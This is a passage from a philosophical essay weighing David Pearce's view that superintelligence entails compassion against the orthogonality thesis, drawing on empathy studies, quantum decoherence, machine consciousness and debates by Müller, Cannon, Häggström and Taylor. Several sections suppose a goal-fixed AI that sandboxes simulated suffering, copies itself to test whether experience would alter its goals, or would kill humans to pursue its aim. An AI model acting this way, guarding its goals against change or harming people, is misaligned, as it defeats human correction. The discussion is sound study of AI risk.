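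Lewis's remark that the device lacks the information "in usable form" gives Pearce some support. For a machine with limited time, the only practical way to predict what a person in agony will do might be to produce something like the agony and see what happens. But this would be a matter of convenience, and engineers might find another way.

Lewis also rejected the identification thesis, the claim that by having an experience you learn exactly what its felt quality is. Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, regards this rejection as crucial to Lewis's account. Pearce relies on something like the thesis when he says that agony reveals its own badness. If Lewis is right, someone in agony knows that it is dreadful but may not know what the dreadfulness consists of. One suggestion is that it consists of Yudkowsky's internal record of motivation.

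### Which answers help Pearce

We can combine the answers to Bensinger's two questions in four ways.

| Can a mind feel agony without wanting it to stop? | Can a mind know all about agony without feeling it? | What a superintelligence that knew all about agony would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It might never feel agony, and might not mind if it did |
| Yes | No | It would feel agony but might not mind |
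| No | Yes | Agony would move it if it felt any, but it might never feel any |
| No | No | Some part of it would feel agony and want it to stop |

Only the last row supports Pearce. He may well be right that nobody finds a pain dreadful without wanting it to end, since the experiments on pain are compatible with that view. His claim about knowledge is weaker, because someone who accepts any of the three replies to Jackson can say that a machine knows every fact about agony without having felt it. Even the last row implies only that some part of the superintelligence wants the pain to end, and that desire may not affect what the superintelligence does.

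### Pain behind a wall

Suppose a paperclip maximizer predicts how a patient will behave by running a complete simulation of her brain. One commenter in the 2013 thread argued that the simulated patient would really suffer. The commenter added that we should say the machine is in pain too, because we say a person is in pain even though only part of the brain produces the pain.

Yudkowsky agreed that the simulation would quite likely suffer, and thought that a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to avoid this. But he didn't accept that the machine would always have to suffer to make its predictions. His example was Goodstein sequences, which are lists of whole numbers that follow a fixed rule. The sequence that starts from 3 runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one that starts from 4 rises to gigantic numbers, and the number of steps it takes is over 120 million digits long. Mathematicians have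 proved that every such sequence ends at 0, so a program that answers "0" is right about where any of them ends, without calculating any steps. A machine might similarly find out what a patient will do without reproducing everything that happens in her.

Even if a machine reproduces a patient's pain when it simulates her, it can still keep that pain from affecting its decisions. Security researchers routinely run a computer virus inside an isolated copy of a computer, where it can delete files without harming the researchers' own. A machine could simulate a suffering patient in the same way and give its planning system only the prediction that she will try to call the police. Shminux, a participant in the 2013 thread, said he would deliberately design a paperclip maximizer this way so that nothing it learned about people could interfere with its goal.

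Pearce can object that the planning system would have only a report about agony, so the machine as a whole wouldn't understand it. Shminux was prepared to grant this, because the machine would make paperclips either way. Even if the planning system felt the agony itself, the machine wouldn't necessarily be kind, because its motive to stop the pain could still be weaker than its goal of making paperclips.

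A commenter more sympathetic to Pearce made a better objection, arguing that a machine can't know in advance which knowledge will help it make paperclips. To become as capable as possible, it would have to investigate everything, including what pain is like, and it may discover only afterwards that the experience has changed its goals. Someone replied that Gandhi would refuse to read a book that offered him great power but would probably turn him evil. The commenter answered that Gandhi couldn't know what the book would do until he had read it.

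The machine could use the wall here too. It could copy itself, let the copy feel the agony, and watch whether the copy kept making paperclips. If the copy lost interest, the machine would delete it and avoid the experience. This assumes a machine careful enough to test itself and clever enough to make the wall secure, and an early machine might be neither. But such an accident could change a goal in any direction, so it gives no particular reason to expect compassion.

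### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what somebody feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. A person can have trouble with one and not the other. In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with autism and boys with psychopathic tendencies. The autistic boys had trouble with tasks about what other people were thinking but reported ordinary concern for victims of aggression, while the boys with psychopathic tendencies showed the opposite pattern. Pearce's habit of calling unfeeling machines "autistic" is therefore misleading as well as unkind. Many autistic people find others hard to read but are upset by their pain, whereas the machine he fears would read people well without being upset.

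Pearce replies that reading people without sharing their feelings is an inferior kind of understanding. In the HedWeb archive, he tells a commenter that anyone who finds another creature's panic enjoyable has misrepresented it, because there is nothing enjoyable about being panic-stricken. He compares this to having an electrode in the brain that makes everything seem funny, even your own child drowning. But people who enjoy somebody else's misery don't usually think the victim is enjoying it. A football supporter, for example, delights in the despair of rival fans because he knows how they feel.

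Some evidence supports Pearce's idea that we understand pain partly by sharing it. In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues scanned the brains of 16 women while either they or their partners received painful electric shocks. The anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which are associated with the unpleasantness of pain, responded in both cases. Areas that register the location and strength of pain responded only when the woman herself was shocked. So the women seem to have shared the unpleasantness of their partners' pain, which is the part Pearce cares about most.

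However, these women were watching men they loved. In a later experiment, Singer's group had people watch strangers receive shocks after a game in which some had played fairly and others hadn't. Men responded much less to the pain of the unfair players, and areas of the brain associated with reward became more active, especially in men who said they wanted revenge. These men presumably knew that the shocks hurt the unfair players as much as anyone else, so how much of the pain they shared seems to have depended on how they already felt about the person.

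Sharing someone's distress also doesn't always lead people to relieve it. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues asked 44 female students to watch a woman called Elaine receive electric shocks, which were fake, and gave them the chance to take her place. Half had read that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, which Batson expected to make them more concerned for her. The other half had read that she was very different. Some students could leave after two of the ten rounds, and the rest would have to watch them all.

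| | Took Elaine's place when they could leave early | Took her place when they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Thought Elaine was unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Thought Elaine was like them | 91% | 82% |

Most of the students who thought Elaine was unlike them helped if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but just two of the 11 did if they could leave. They apparently wanted to stop feeling bad, which they could do just as well by leaving. Those who thought she was like them mostly helped either way. Each group had only 11 students, and other psychologists have offered more selfish explanations of the results. But if Batson is right, the students who stayed to help did so out of concern for Elaine, and a superintelligence could share her distress in every detail without having that concern.

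## Whether a computer that feels nothing could be superintelligent

Pearce thinks nobody can understand agony without feeling it, and he doesn't think digital computers feel anything. If he is right about both, no digital computer will be a full-spectrum superintelligence, though one could still be dangerous. But he also argues that feeling is useful, and that a machine without it would be slower than an animal at finding its way around and easier than a person to outwit. If that is true, the unfeeling superintelligence that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky may never exist.

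### A million pinpricks

Pearce's argument starts from phenomenal binding, which lets you see one red ball roll past although different neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion. He doubts that separate neurons could produce this just by exchanging signals. In *All At Sea?*, published by BLTC Research, which he founded, he imagines millions of Americans each feeling a pinprick. The pinpricks don't add up to one agony, however quickly the Americans communicate. A digital computer works only because its ones and zeros stay separate, so he concludes that it is an aggregate of parts with no unified experience.

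Pearce doesn't think a computer would have a mind even if its parts had feelings. His *Non-Materialist Physicalism* defends the view that physics correctly describes how everything behaves and that everything ultimately consists of experience. On this view, each part of a computer may have its own speck of experience, but the specks don't form a single mind, any more than they do in a rock or in the population of the United States. He says the same of a human brain in dreamless sleep.

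The writer Magnus Vinding interviewed Pearce about this and reduced the argument to four steps, which Pearce accepted. *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (Vinding, 2021) gives them roughly as follows.

1. Each of us has a unified experience.
2. Minds are physical, and nothing exists over and above the physical world.
3. So a unified experience must correspond to a unified physical state.
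4. Only quantum-coherent states are unified in the right way.

The last step relies on quantum superposition. A particle can be in a combination of several states at once, which physicists treat as a single state. The superposition is coherent as long as it stays intact. Vinding points out that someone could accept the first three steps, remain unsure about the fourth, and still doubt that today's computers have minds.

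Functionalists will reject the third step. They hold that what makes something a mental state is what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, seeing one red ball may just mean that information about its colour, shape and motion reaches the parts of the brain that control speech, memory and hand movement, and that these parts can use it together, so no single physical state has to correspond to the ball.

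The physicist Max Tegmark makes a related point, which Pearce quotes in *All At Sea?*. A guitar string consists of separate atoms, but its vibration belongs to the whole string, and Tegmark thinks thoughts are patterns of this kind in the brain. Pearce replies that a crowd doing a Mexican wave looks like a wave only to somebody watching from above, and nobody is looking down on the neurons. His comparison doesn't quite fit the guitar string, which moves the air whether or not anyone is listening. But a pattern can have effects without feeling like anything, so Tegmark hasn't explained why experience feels unified either.

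### Quantum minds

Pearce conjectures that when you see a moving ball, the neurons that respond to its colour, shape and motion are briefly in a superposition, and that this superposition is your experience of the ball. It breaks up almost at once and another replaces it.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long such states could last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its outer membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would therefore have a million ions on both sides of the membrane at once. If a water molecule bounces off one of these ions, its path depends on where the ion was, and this is enough to destroy the superposition, a process called decoherence. A neuron with only one ion crossing its membrane would lose its superposition in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, a collision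 with any one of them is enough, so the time falls to about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

| What is in the superposition | What destroys it | Time it lasts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron, firing and not firing | Collisions with other ions | 10⁻²⁰ |
| A neuron, firing and not firing | Collisions with water molecules | 10⁻²⁰ |
| A neuron, firing and not firing | Electrical pull of a nearby ion | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| An electrical disturbance in a microtubule | Electrical pull of a more distant ion | 10⁻¹³ |

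Speech and thought take between a hundredth of a second and a second. A thought that takes a tenth of a second lasts a trillion times as long as the longest-lived superposition in the table. Tegmark concluded that the brain is a classical system, so scientists can ignore quantum coherence when they model how it thinks.

*The Biointelligence Explosion* gives 10⁻¹³ seconds as Tegmark's estimate of how long quantum coherence lasts in the brain. That figure is for microtubules, the hollow tubes that help cells keep their shape, where the physicist Roger Penrose thinks quantum computing takes place. Tegmark's times for neurons, which matter to Pearce's conjecture, are a million to ten million times shorter. Pearce's later work takes this into account and suggests that the brain may run through 10²⁰ or more "frames" a second.

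Other physicists have argued over these numbers, mostly the one for microtubules. *Quantum Models of Mind* finds a mistaken assumption about temperature in one criticism of Tegmark's calculation. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* accepts that neurons lose coherence extremely fast and infers that they can't keep it long enough for quantum computing. A reply to Tegmark with the same title as his paper, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), defends a different quantum theory of the mind, which doesn't rely on the effects that quantum computers use. This defense doesn't help Pearce, who thinks the brain is a quantum computer.

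Pearce accepts Tegmark's decoherence times but rejects his assumption that a brain state needs time to produce an experience. If physical things consist of experience, a superposition is already an experience, however briefly it lasts. Pearce concedes that if this view is false, Tegmark's argument is "decisive". Pearce's quantum conjecture therefore depends on a claim about matter that most people find hard to believe, though Mørch notes in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* that a significant minority endorses theories such as dualism, idealism and panpsychism. Pearce counts his own view as both idealism and physicalism.

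Pearce admits that superpositions also form and break up in an ordinary computer chip, which is a worse problem for the argument against computers. On his view, each of them should be a fleeting experience too. The difference must then be that the brain's superpositions match what it is perceiving, while the chip's are meaningless noise. Pearce thinks a kind of natural selection among quantum states, which the physicist Wojciech Zurek calls quantum Darwinism, keeps the brain's superpositions orderly. Pearce told Vinding that he would love to read a paper applying the idea to the nervous system, but that he isn't capable of writing it. Until somebody writes one, he has no explanation of why the brain's superpositions would be orderly and the chip's would not.

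### How to test the conjecture

Pearce proposes an experiment in which researchers would grow a network of living neurons in a dish and train it to recognise several inputs. They would use ordinary recording methods to identify which neurons fire together when the network recognises each input. They would then use molecular matter-wave interferometry to look for signs that exactly those neurons had been in a superposition. In this technique, physicists send molecules through a fine grating and look for an interference pattern, which appears only if each molecule has behaved like a wave.

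The experimenters might find no interference, which would suggest that quantum mechanics breaks down in neurons. They might find interference among random groups of neurons unrelated to what the network had recognised, as most physicists would presumably expect. Pearce predicts that the neurons in superposition will be the ones that fired together.

Nobody can do the experiment yet. Pearce's examples of successful interferometry are molecules with 60 or 70 carbon atoms, and a neuron is far bigger. Living neurons must also stay warm, and heat is one of the main causes of decoherence. Pearce told Vinding that the conjecture is "a hypothesis, no more" and that he wasn't especially optimistic about a quick answer. In *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, his slides for a conference on machine consciousness in Berkeley, Pearce (2026) still calls digital minds impossible, but he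 asks his audience to believe this only if the experiment vindicates him.

If the match turned up, Pearce would have good evidence that brains bind features in a way that ordinary computers can't. If it didn't, he would have to look for another explanation of how brains do it, and if that turned out to be ordinary signaling between neurons, he would lose his reason for denying that a computer could do the same.

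### Other views of machine consciousness

Functionalists often defend machine consciousness with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace Maria's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals in the same circumstances. She behaves as before and says that coffee smells the same. If chips can't support experience, her experience must fade or vanish along the way while she insists that nothing has changed. David Chalmers, who developed this argument, finds it much more plausible that her experience stays the same. Pearce will say that the chips couldn't do everything the neurons do, because some of it is quantum-mechanical. Maria would then behave differently, perhaps like someone who can no longer see motion.

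The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computers can be conscious. He defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on features of living things. Seth thinks that feelings such as fear and hunger arise as the brain predicts and controls the state of its own body, and that this is part of how living cells keep themselves going. A digital computer can run the same program on many kinds of hardware, and nothing in the program has to stay alive. Simulating a brain might therefore not produce consciousness, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Seth won the 2025 Berggruen Prize for an essay on the subject, "The Mythology of Conscious AI".

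Seth and Pearce agree that today's AI systems almost certainly feel nothing, but their reasons have different implications for whether an unfeeling machine could be superintelligent. Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as separate things that happen to go together in humans, so his view gives no reason to expect such a machine to be bad at anything.

Other researchers, including Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), check particular AI systems for indicators of consciousness, which are features that leading scientific theories imply a conscious system should have. According to one theory, for example, a conscious brain broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes at once, so an AI system that did this would have one of the indicators. In a 2023 report, a group led by Butlin and Long judged that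 no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical obstacle to building one that had the indicators. Their method mostly suits people who already think that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness. If Seth or Pearce is right, a machine could have every indicator and feel nothing.

There is no consensus on these questions. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 39 per cent of the philosophers who answered thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, and about 27 per cent thought that none would. Asking a language model whether it has feelings is little help, because it learns from text by people who often describe theirs, and would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

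### What Pearce thinks feeling is for

Pearce believes that binding lets animals react quickly. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and a computer chip is millions of times faster. Yet in 2012 bumblebees, whose brains are the size of a sesame seed, got around far better than the best walking robots. He infers that brains do something ordinary computers can't, and he cites patients who can't see motion and have great trouble crossing a road.

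However, a human brain can make up for the slowness of its neurons by having about 86 billion of them work at the same time. The patients' difficulty crossing roads doesn't show that feeling is useful either, because they have lost the combined information along with the combined experience. A computer that couldn't combine information about position and speed would have the same difficulty.

Pearce expects engineers to find ways round the binding problem, but he told Vinding that these are "just workarounds". Driverless taxis already combine data from several kinds of sensor in real time and carry passengers through busy cities. Workarounds can therefore be good enough for practical tasks such as stopping for a child.

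Pearce's second argument is that a computer that feels nothing couldn't predict people the way we predict one another, by thinking about their beliefs and wishes. He thinks this ability grows out of our own unified experience, so a machine without experience couldn't acquire it. A computer also couldn't predict what a person will do by calculating the behavior of every atom in their body, because this would take longer than the age of the universe. He expected a hostile AI of this kind to be vulnerable to what he called "the low cunning of Machiavellian apes", meaning humans.

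This leaves out a third way of predicting people, which is learning from their past behavior. Pearce admits that this works in simple cases, such as predicting that Fred will walk to the bus stop again today. A system trained on a large share of everything people have written can learn much subtler habits, including how they talk when they are jealous or about to give in. Pearce also objects that a prediction can change what it predicts, as when people hear that a bank will fail and rush to withdraw their money. That is true, but it is equally a problem for forecasters who have feelings.

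Pearce is more convincing when he says that a machine without experience can't fully investigate experience. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), he describes full-spectrum superintelligence as "Turing plus Shulgin", after Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and Alexander Shulgin, a chemist who made new psychedelic drugs and tried them himself. A machine that can't try a drug has to give it to volunteers and rely on their reports, as a colour-blind scientist would when studying colour vision, and this may leave it permanently ignorant of something. But that ignorance would seriously weaken a machine that was trying to gain power only if knowing what an experience is like gave it some advantage that the reports didn't.

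In 2012 Pearce hedged, writing that given how little anyone understands about consciousness, it is "probably safest to be agnostic" about whether machines will ever match human abilities to model the world and read minds in most open-ended situations.

### What digital systems do now

Recent AI systems provide some evidence about this. Since they run on ordinary digital computers, Pearce classes them all as zombies.

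ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which an AI system gets no instructions and must work out the goal by exploring. People can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The best score in March was about half of one per cent. So a digital computer can work out what to do in some environments that nobody prepared it for. But these environments change only when the system acts, so they don't test the speed that Pearce thinks binding provides.

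*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. The best score in July 2025, on an earlier version of the tier, was about 5 per cent. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it hasn't made public. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that many come with proofs that a computer can check, and that OpenAI says the others could contain errors. These results don't contradict Pearce, who always expected faster computers to get better at formal reasoning.

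Persuasion is more awkward for him, because he includes reading other minds among his criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence and thinks humans excel at it. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If an unfeeling machine can beat professionals at changing people's minds, it is hard to maintain that it must be less cunning than humans.

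An AI system can persuade people without much idea of who they are, so its persuasiveness doesn't show that it can read their minds. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded mainly by packing their messages with information, and that tailoring the messages to the individual added little. A single conversation also doesn't test whether a machine could deceive determined opponents for months. Pearce's prediction that people would outwit a hostile AI could still be right, but he can no longer support it by saying that unfeeling machines are bad at dealing with people.

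None of these results shows whether a system meets the criteria most closely tied to experience. A score on ARC-AGI-3 or a donation doesn't show whether the system had a unified experience, or a self that could have one. The results also don't show whether it can tell what matters in Pearce's sense, or reason within unfamiliar kinds of experience, as someone does in a lucid dream. Pearce could therefore say in 2026, without contradicting himself, that we will soon have "quasi-superintelligences, but not alien minds". But this is very different from his picture of machines that people could easily fool.

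### If the machines feel nothing

If Pearce or Seth is right that digital computers feel nothing, Pearce's case for benevolence doesn't apply to them, and they might still be supremely good at reaching their goals.

Pearce accepts that this is dangerous, and warned in 2012 that we underestimate the risk "at our peril". But he thought the biggest threat to sentient life was human nature, with its taste for war, rather than an AI that rewrote itself and ran out of control. He worried less about machines partly because he expected them to be poor at modelling the world and easy to trick. That reason weakens as they improve in both respects.

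Pearce expects digital quasi-superintelligences soon, but even on his more hopeful recent estimate, our genetically altered descendants won't become full-spectrum superintelligences until later this century. If both forecasts are right, unfeeling machines will be running much of the world before any full-spectrum mind exists to keep them in check, and they may decide whether such minds ever exist.

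### If they feel something

If functionalists are right, some digital systems may come to have feelings, and Pearce's argument might then apply to them, but only if those feelings included pleasure and pain. Pearce thinks it is possible that quantum computers will have unified experiences, since they keep their superpositions intact for much longer than a brain does. But he told Vinding that he saw no more reason to expect them to feel pleasure and pain than to experience the taste of garlic. He guesses that pleasure and pain depend on the chemistry of carbon and liquid water. If so, a quantum computer could be conscious and still know nothing about suffering.

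A machine might instead suffer whenever the number of paperclips falls. It would know from its own experience that agony is awful, and it might also be excellent at working out when people are in agony. Among machines that people might build, this is about the most favourable case for Pearce's view, but the machine could still be indifferent to every agony except its own. Human beings also know that agony is awful and can tell when others are in it, and they still run slaughterhouses and fight wars.

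If machines can become highly intelligent with or without feelings, a company that found its system's compassion inconvenient might be able to build the next one without feelings. A functionalist can accept this, because two equally capable systems may organise their information in different ways, only one of which produces feelings. To deny it, Pearce would have to show that a powerful machine needs some ability that is impossible without feeling. The strongest candidate is skill at handling people, and machines are already doing well at that.

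If a machine could suffer, people might harm it by copying it, retraining it or running it without rest. Pearce thinks this danger is real for computers built from living neurons, and he objects to the "reckless development" of miniature brains in laboratories. He thinks it isn't real for digital computers, but he admits in his 2026 slides that he probably talks nonsense about consciousness himself. He asks what playing safe would involve but doesn't answer.

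## Whether the two sides mean the same by "intelligence" and "possible"

A digital computer that outdid us in every science and profession but felt nothing would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, though not a full-spectrum one by Pearce's. If they agreed about everything this machine would do, they would be disagreeing only about a word. Some of the dispute over the orthogonality thesis is like this. The word "possible" causes a similar problem, because many people who deny that a superintelligence could have almost any goal mean only that it probably wouldn't.

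### One word in two premises

The philosophers Vincent Müller (not the Jonatas Müller of LessWrong) and Michael Cannon think the usual argument for fearing superintelligent AI relies on a double meaning. Their 2021 paper, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, sets out the argument as follows.

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
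3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, meaning that it might wipe us out.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The argument would then fail for the same reason as "feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark".

Müller and Cannon think the first premise needs general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, because a machine that outdid us at nearly everything would be hard to control. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, needs only instrumental intelligence, Bostrom's thin sense of the word. They try using the same sense in both premises and find a problem with each.

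If both premises are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the second. A man who had grown up wanting only to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, decide that it wasn't, and stop. People do sometimes change their goals in this way, so Müller and Cannon expect a mind that outdoes us at everything to be able to do so too.

Müller and Cannon doubt the first premise if both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it is no danger to anyone because it has no information about anything outside the game. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could reason this far wouldn't also consider whether winning at Go matters. They imagine an improved version that can work out that killing all humans would help it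 win, but supposedly can't think that some things are more important than Go.

One of their own examples suggests an answer. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war. The general thinks much more widely than the soldier, but she questions the battle because she wants to win the war. A Go machine could similarly give up one game to win a thousand later, without reconsidering its goal of winning at Go.

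### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He finds it hard to name any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. A Go machine that works out that it needs electricity is using its intelligence to win, and this is enough to make it dangerous.

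Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, including the thought that killing everyone would be bad. But we can consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, and greater intelligence makes us less likely to believe it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", a superintelligent Go machine will reject the claim that killing everyone is bad when doing so leaves the number of wins unchanged. If "bad" means "reduces the world's pleasure minus its suffering", the machine may accept the claim and kill everyone anyway, because its only goal is to win at Go.

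The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow outlook, see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal, and switch. Häggström answered that such a machine's real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, so it would never have been a paperclip maximizer.

This answer makes the thesis true partly by definition, because whatever the machine does, Häggström can say that it was pursuing its real goal all along. He admits that this is somewhat circular, since he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Pearce also relies partly on definition when he refuses to call a mind that ignores suffering a full-spectrum superintelligence.

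His reply would fail if all four of the realists' premises were true, a combination he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and concludes that it makes an AI catastrophe less likely but not impossible.

Müller and Cannon agree that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, but they don't think it would be a general superintelligence. That part of the disagreement is mostly verbal for anyone who wants to know whether to worry about such an AI.

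Suppose engineers build a machine to make paperclips, and it can predict, plan, persuade and invent better than all of us together. Häggström expects it to keep its goal even if it examines that goal, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. Müller and Cannon expect it to be able to examine its goal as a thoughtful person would, and perhaps give it up. These are different predictions about the same machine, so this part of the disagreement isn't about the meaning of "intelligence".

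Müller and Cannon's evidence is that people question their goals. But someone who gives up counting sand usually does so because they want something else, such as company or useful work. Häggström adds that we may change our goals so readily because we don't clearly know what they are, which wouldn't be true of a paperclip maximizer.

### Arguing about "understand"

The word "understand" caused the same trouble in the 2013 LessWrong discussion. One commenter told a defender of Pearce's view that if understanding pain has to include sharing it, he and his opponents disagreed only about a word. The same goes for Pearce's point about bats, since people who use "understand" to mean "predict" can agree that predicting where a bat will fly doesn't tell them what echolocation feels like.

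Another commenter imagined a paperclip maximizer that is useless with machinery and works as a village's therapist and life coach. In return, dozens of villagers make paperclips by hand from a spool of wire. They would keep making them whether or not it really understands its clients.

### Pearce's concession

Pearce also suggested in 2013 judging the thesis separately for biological minds with a pleasure–pain axis and for hypothetical paperclip maximizers. He said he still struggled with the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. But if we grant that one is feasible and even probable, he wrote, "then I agree the Orthogonality thesis is most likely true". The thesis requires only that such a machine could exist, so he could have agreed without granting that one is probable.

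He struggled partly because he thought a paperclip maximizer that hadn't grasped the nature of agony was like an inventor building a perpetual motion machine without grasping the second law of thermodynamics. The inventor would stop once he grasped the law, because it shows that his machine won't work. But learning what agony is like doesn't show that a factory can't make paperclips.

The concession narrows the dispute considerably, because the pleasure–pain axis need not constrain a machine that has no pleasure or pain. The two sides still disagree about whether such a machine could be superintelligent, which depends on whether feeling is useful, and about biological minds. Pearce expects superintelligent posthumans to end suffering because he assumes, in what he calls a controversial assumption, that they will have lost the illusion of being at the centre of the world. A commenter replied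 that Pearce had only identified a trait they will lack, and that we would also need a reason to expect impartial minds to do well. He suspected that agents who favour their own point of view would gather more resources.

Pearce says that rational biological agents will tend to end suffering, and defenders of the thesis say that some could do otherwise. These claims don't quite contradict each other.

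### Possible and likely

The orthogonality thesis doesn't tell us how likely a superintelligence is to be hostile, just as knowing that a baker could put gravel in a loaf of bread tells us almost nothing about how many loaves contain gravel. The Effective Altruism Forum critic who thinks supporters of the thesis exaggerate this danger ran two informal polls on how people understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 people said it implies that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. These samples are tiny, and some people may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no logical connection". But the name adds to the confusion, because many people who use statistics take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

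The critic lists several reasons why intelligence and good conduct might go together in practice. For example, most developers don't want to wipe out the world, and the easiest way to build a powerful mind might be to copy a human brain. He takes no position on how much these reasons matter. On the other side, one commenter pointed out that the thesis is more alarming when combined with instrumental convergence, since agents with very different goals would compete with us for resources. Yudkowsky combines the two and gives further reasons to think the problem is hard. So the criticism applies mainly to people who treat the thesis alone as a forecast.

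Scott Aaronson rejects what he calls the "practical version" of the thesis. In a remark quoted in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, he says that anyone who accepts it can't regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. This is a good objection to the idea that learning never affects people's goals. But pupils already feel sympathy and shame, and lessons that improved all of them might still leave a paperclip maximizer unchanged.

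### Goals that change with intelligence

Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, describes a machine's goal as a point that moves whenever the machine revises the goal. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the point can settle almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is true, it always settles on the goal that morality prescribes. Häggström notes that the point might instead be able to settle in only a limited number of places. Engineers would then have to work out which of these were good and start the machine near one of them.

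Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* defends another position between these extremes, arguing that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same. Taylor rejects Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, which holds that building an agent with an odd goal is no harder than achieving the goal. She also rejects "diagonality", the idea that agents converge on the same goals as their intelligence increases.

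One of Taylor's arguments is that a goal depends on a theory of what exists. A man who wants to please the gods must rethink his goal if he learns that there are none. "Paperclip" is a useful category for people, but a machine that discovers new physics may find that a goal defined in terms of paperclips no longer fits its description of the world. She knows of no satisfactory way to translate old goals into new theories, and says she would change her mind about this argument if somebody found one.

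She also argues that we can't always separate what an agent believes from what it wants. Suppose a paperclip machine is choosing a site for a factory. A valley site would produce 40 million paperclips in a dry year and none in a flood, while a hill site would produce 24 million either way. If the machine thinks the chance of a flood is 20 per cent, it expects 32 million from the valley, so it builds there.

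A second machine doubles the odds of a flood, which makes the chance one in three, but it cares only half as much about each paperclip made during a flood. It scores the valley at 2/3 × 40 million, or about 26.7 million, and the hill at 2/3 × 24 million + 1/3 × 12 million, or 20 million. Both scores are five-sixths of the first machine's, as they would be for any other site, so the two machines always make the same choice. We can't tell from their choices which of them expects more floods. Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, as everyone agrees they do, values probably do too.

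Taylor thinks this argument is weaker than some of her others. A fairly simple reply is that an engineer who built the machines could look inside and see which part makes the forecasts and which part does the scoring. Taylor doubts that this separation would last. She says that when researchers work through simple designs that keep beliefs and values apart, they tend to find that with enough computing power, some process inside the system would develop goals of its own and take over.

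Taylor's model of a mind is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by letting a growing number of programs bet on them. Some of these statements can't be proved or disproved, and the algorithm can end up giving very different probabilities to the same one. The probabilities still change as it runs, because they have to fit with one another. She expects values to behave in much the same way.

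*Orthogonality is Expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises an argument against the strong form by a writer called Beren. He thinks that full generality takes too many resources to be practical, and that real systems will give up some of it to be better at particular tasks. If so, we shouldn't expect a real system to pursue every goal equally well.

Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, though she admits it isn't clear what question she is answering. It is also unclear which values intelligence would be close to. She says her thesis doesn't imply that superintelligences would be good or that moral realists are right. Wei Dai commented that making AI share our values seems as important as ever, as long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values and only some of those values are ones we could call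 ours.

### Whether competition would remove odd goals

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026), the blogger lumpenspace goes further than Taylor. He accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a paperclip maximizer is possible somewhere among all possible minds, but he denies that we should expect a self-improving AI to keep a narrow goal it happened to acquire in training.

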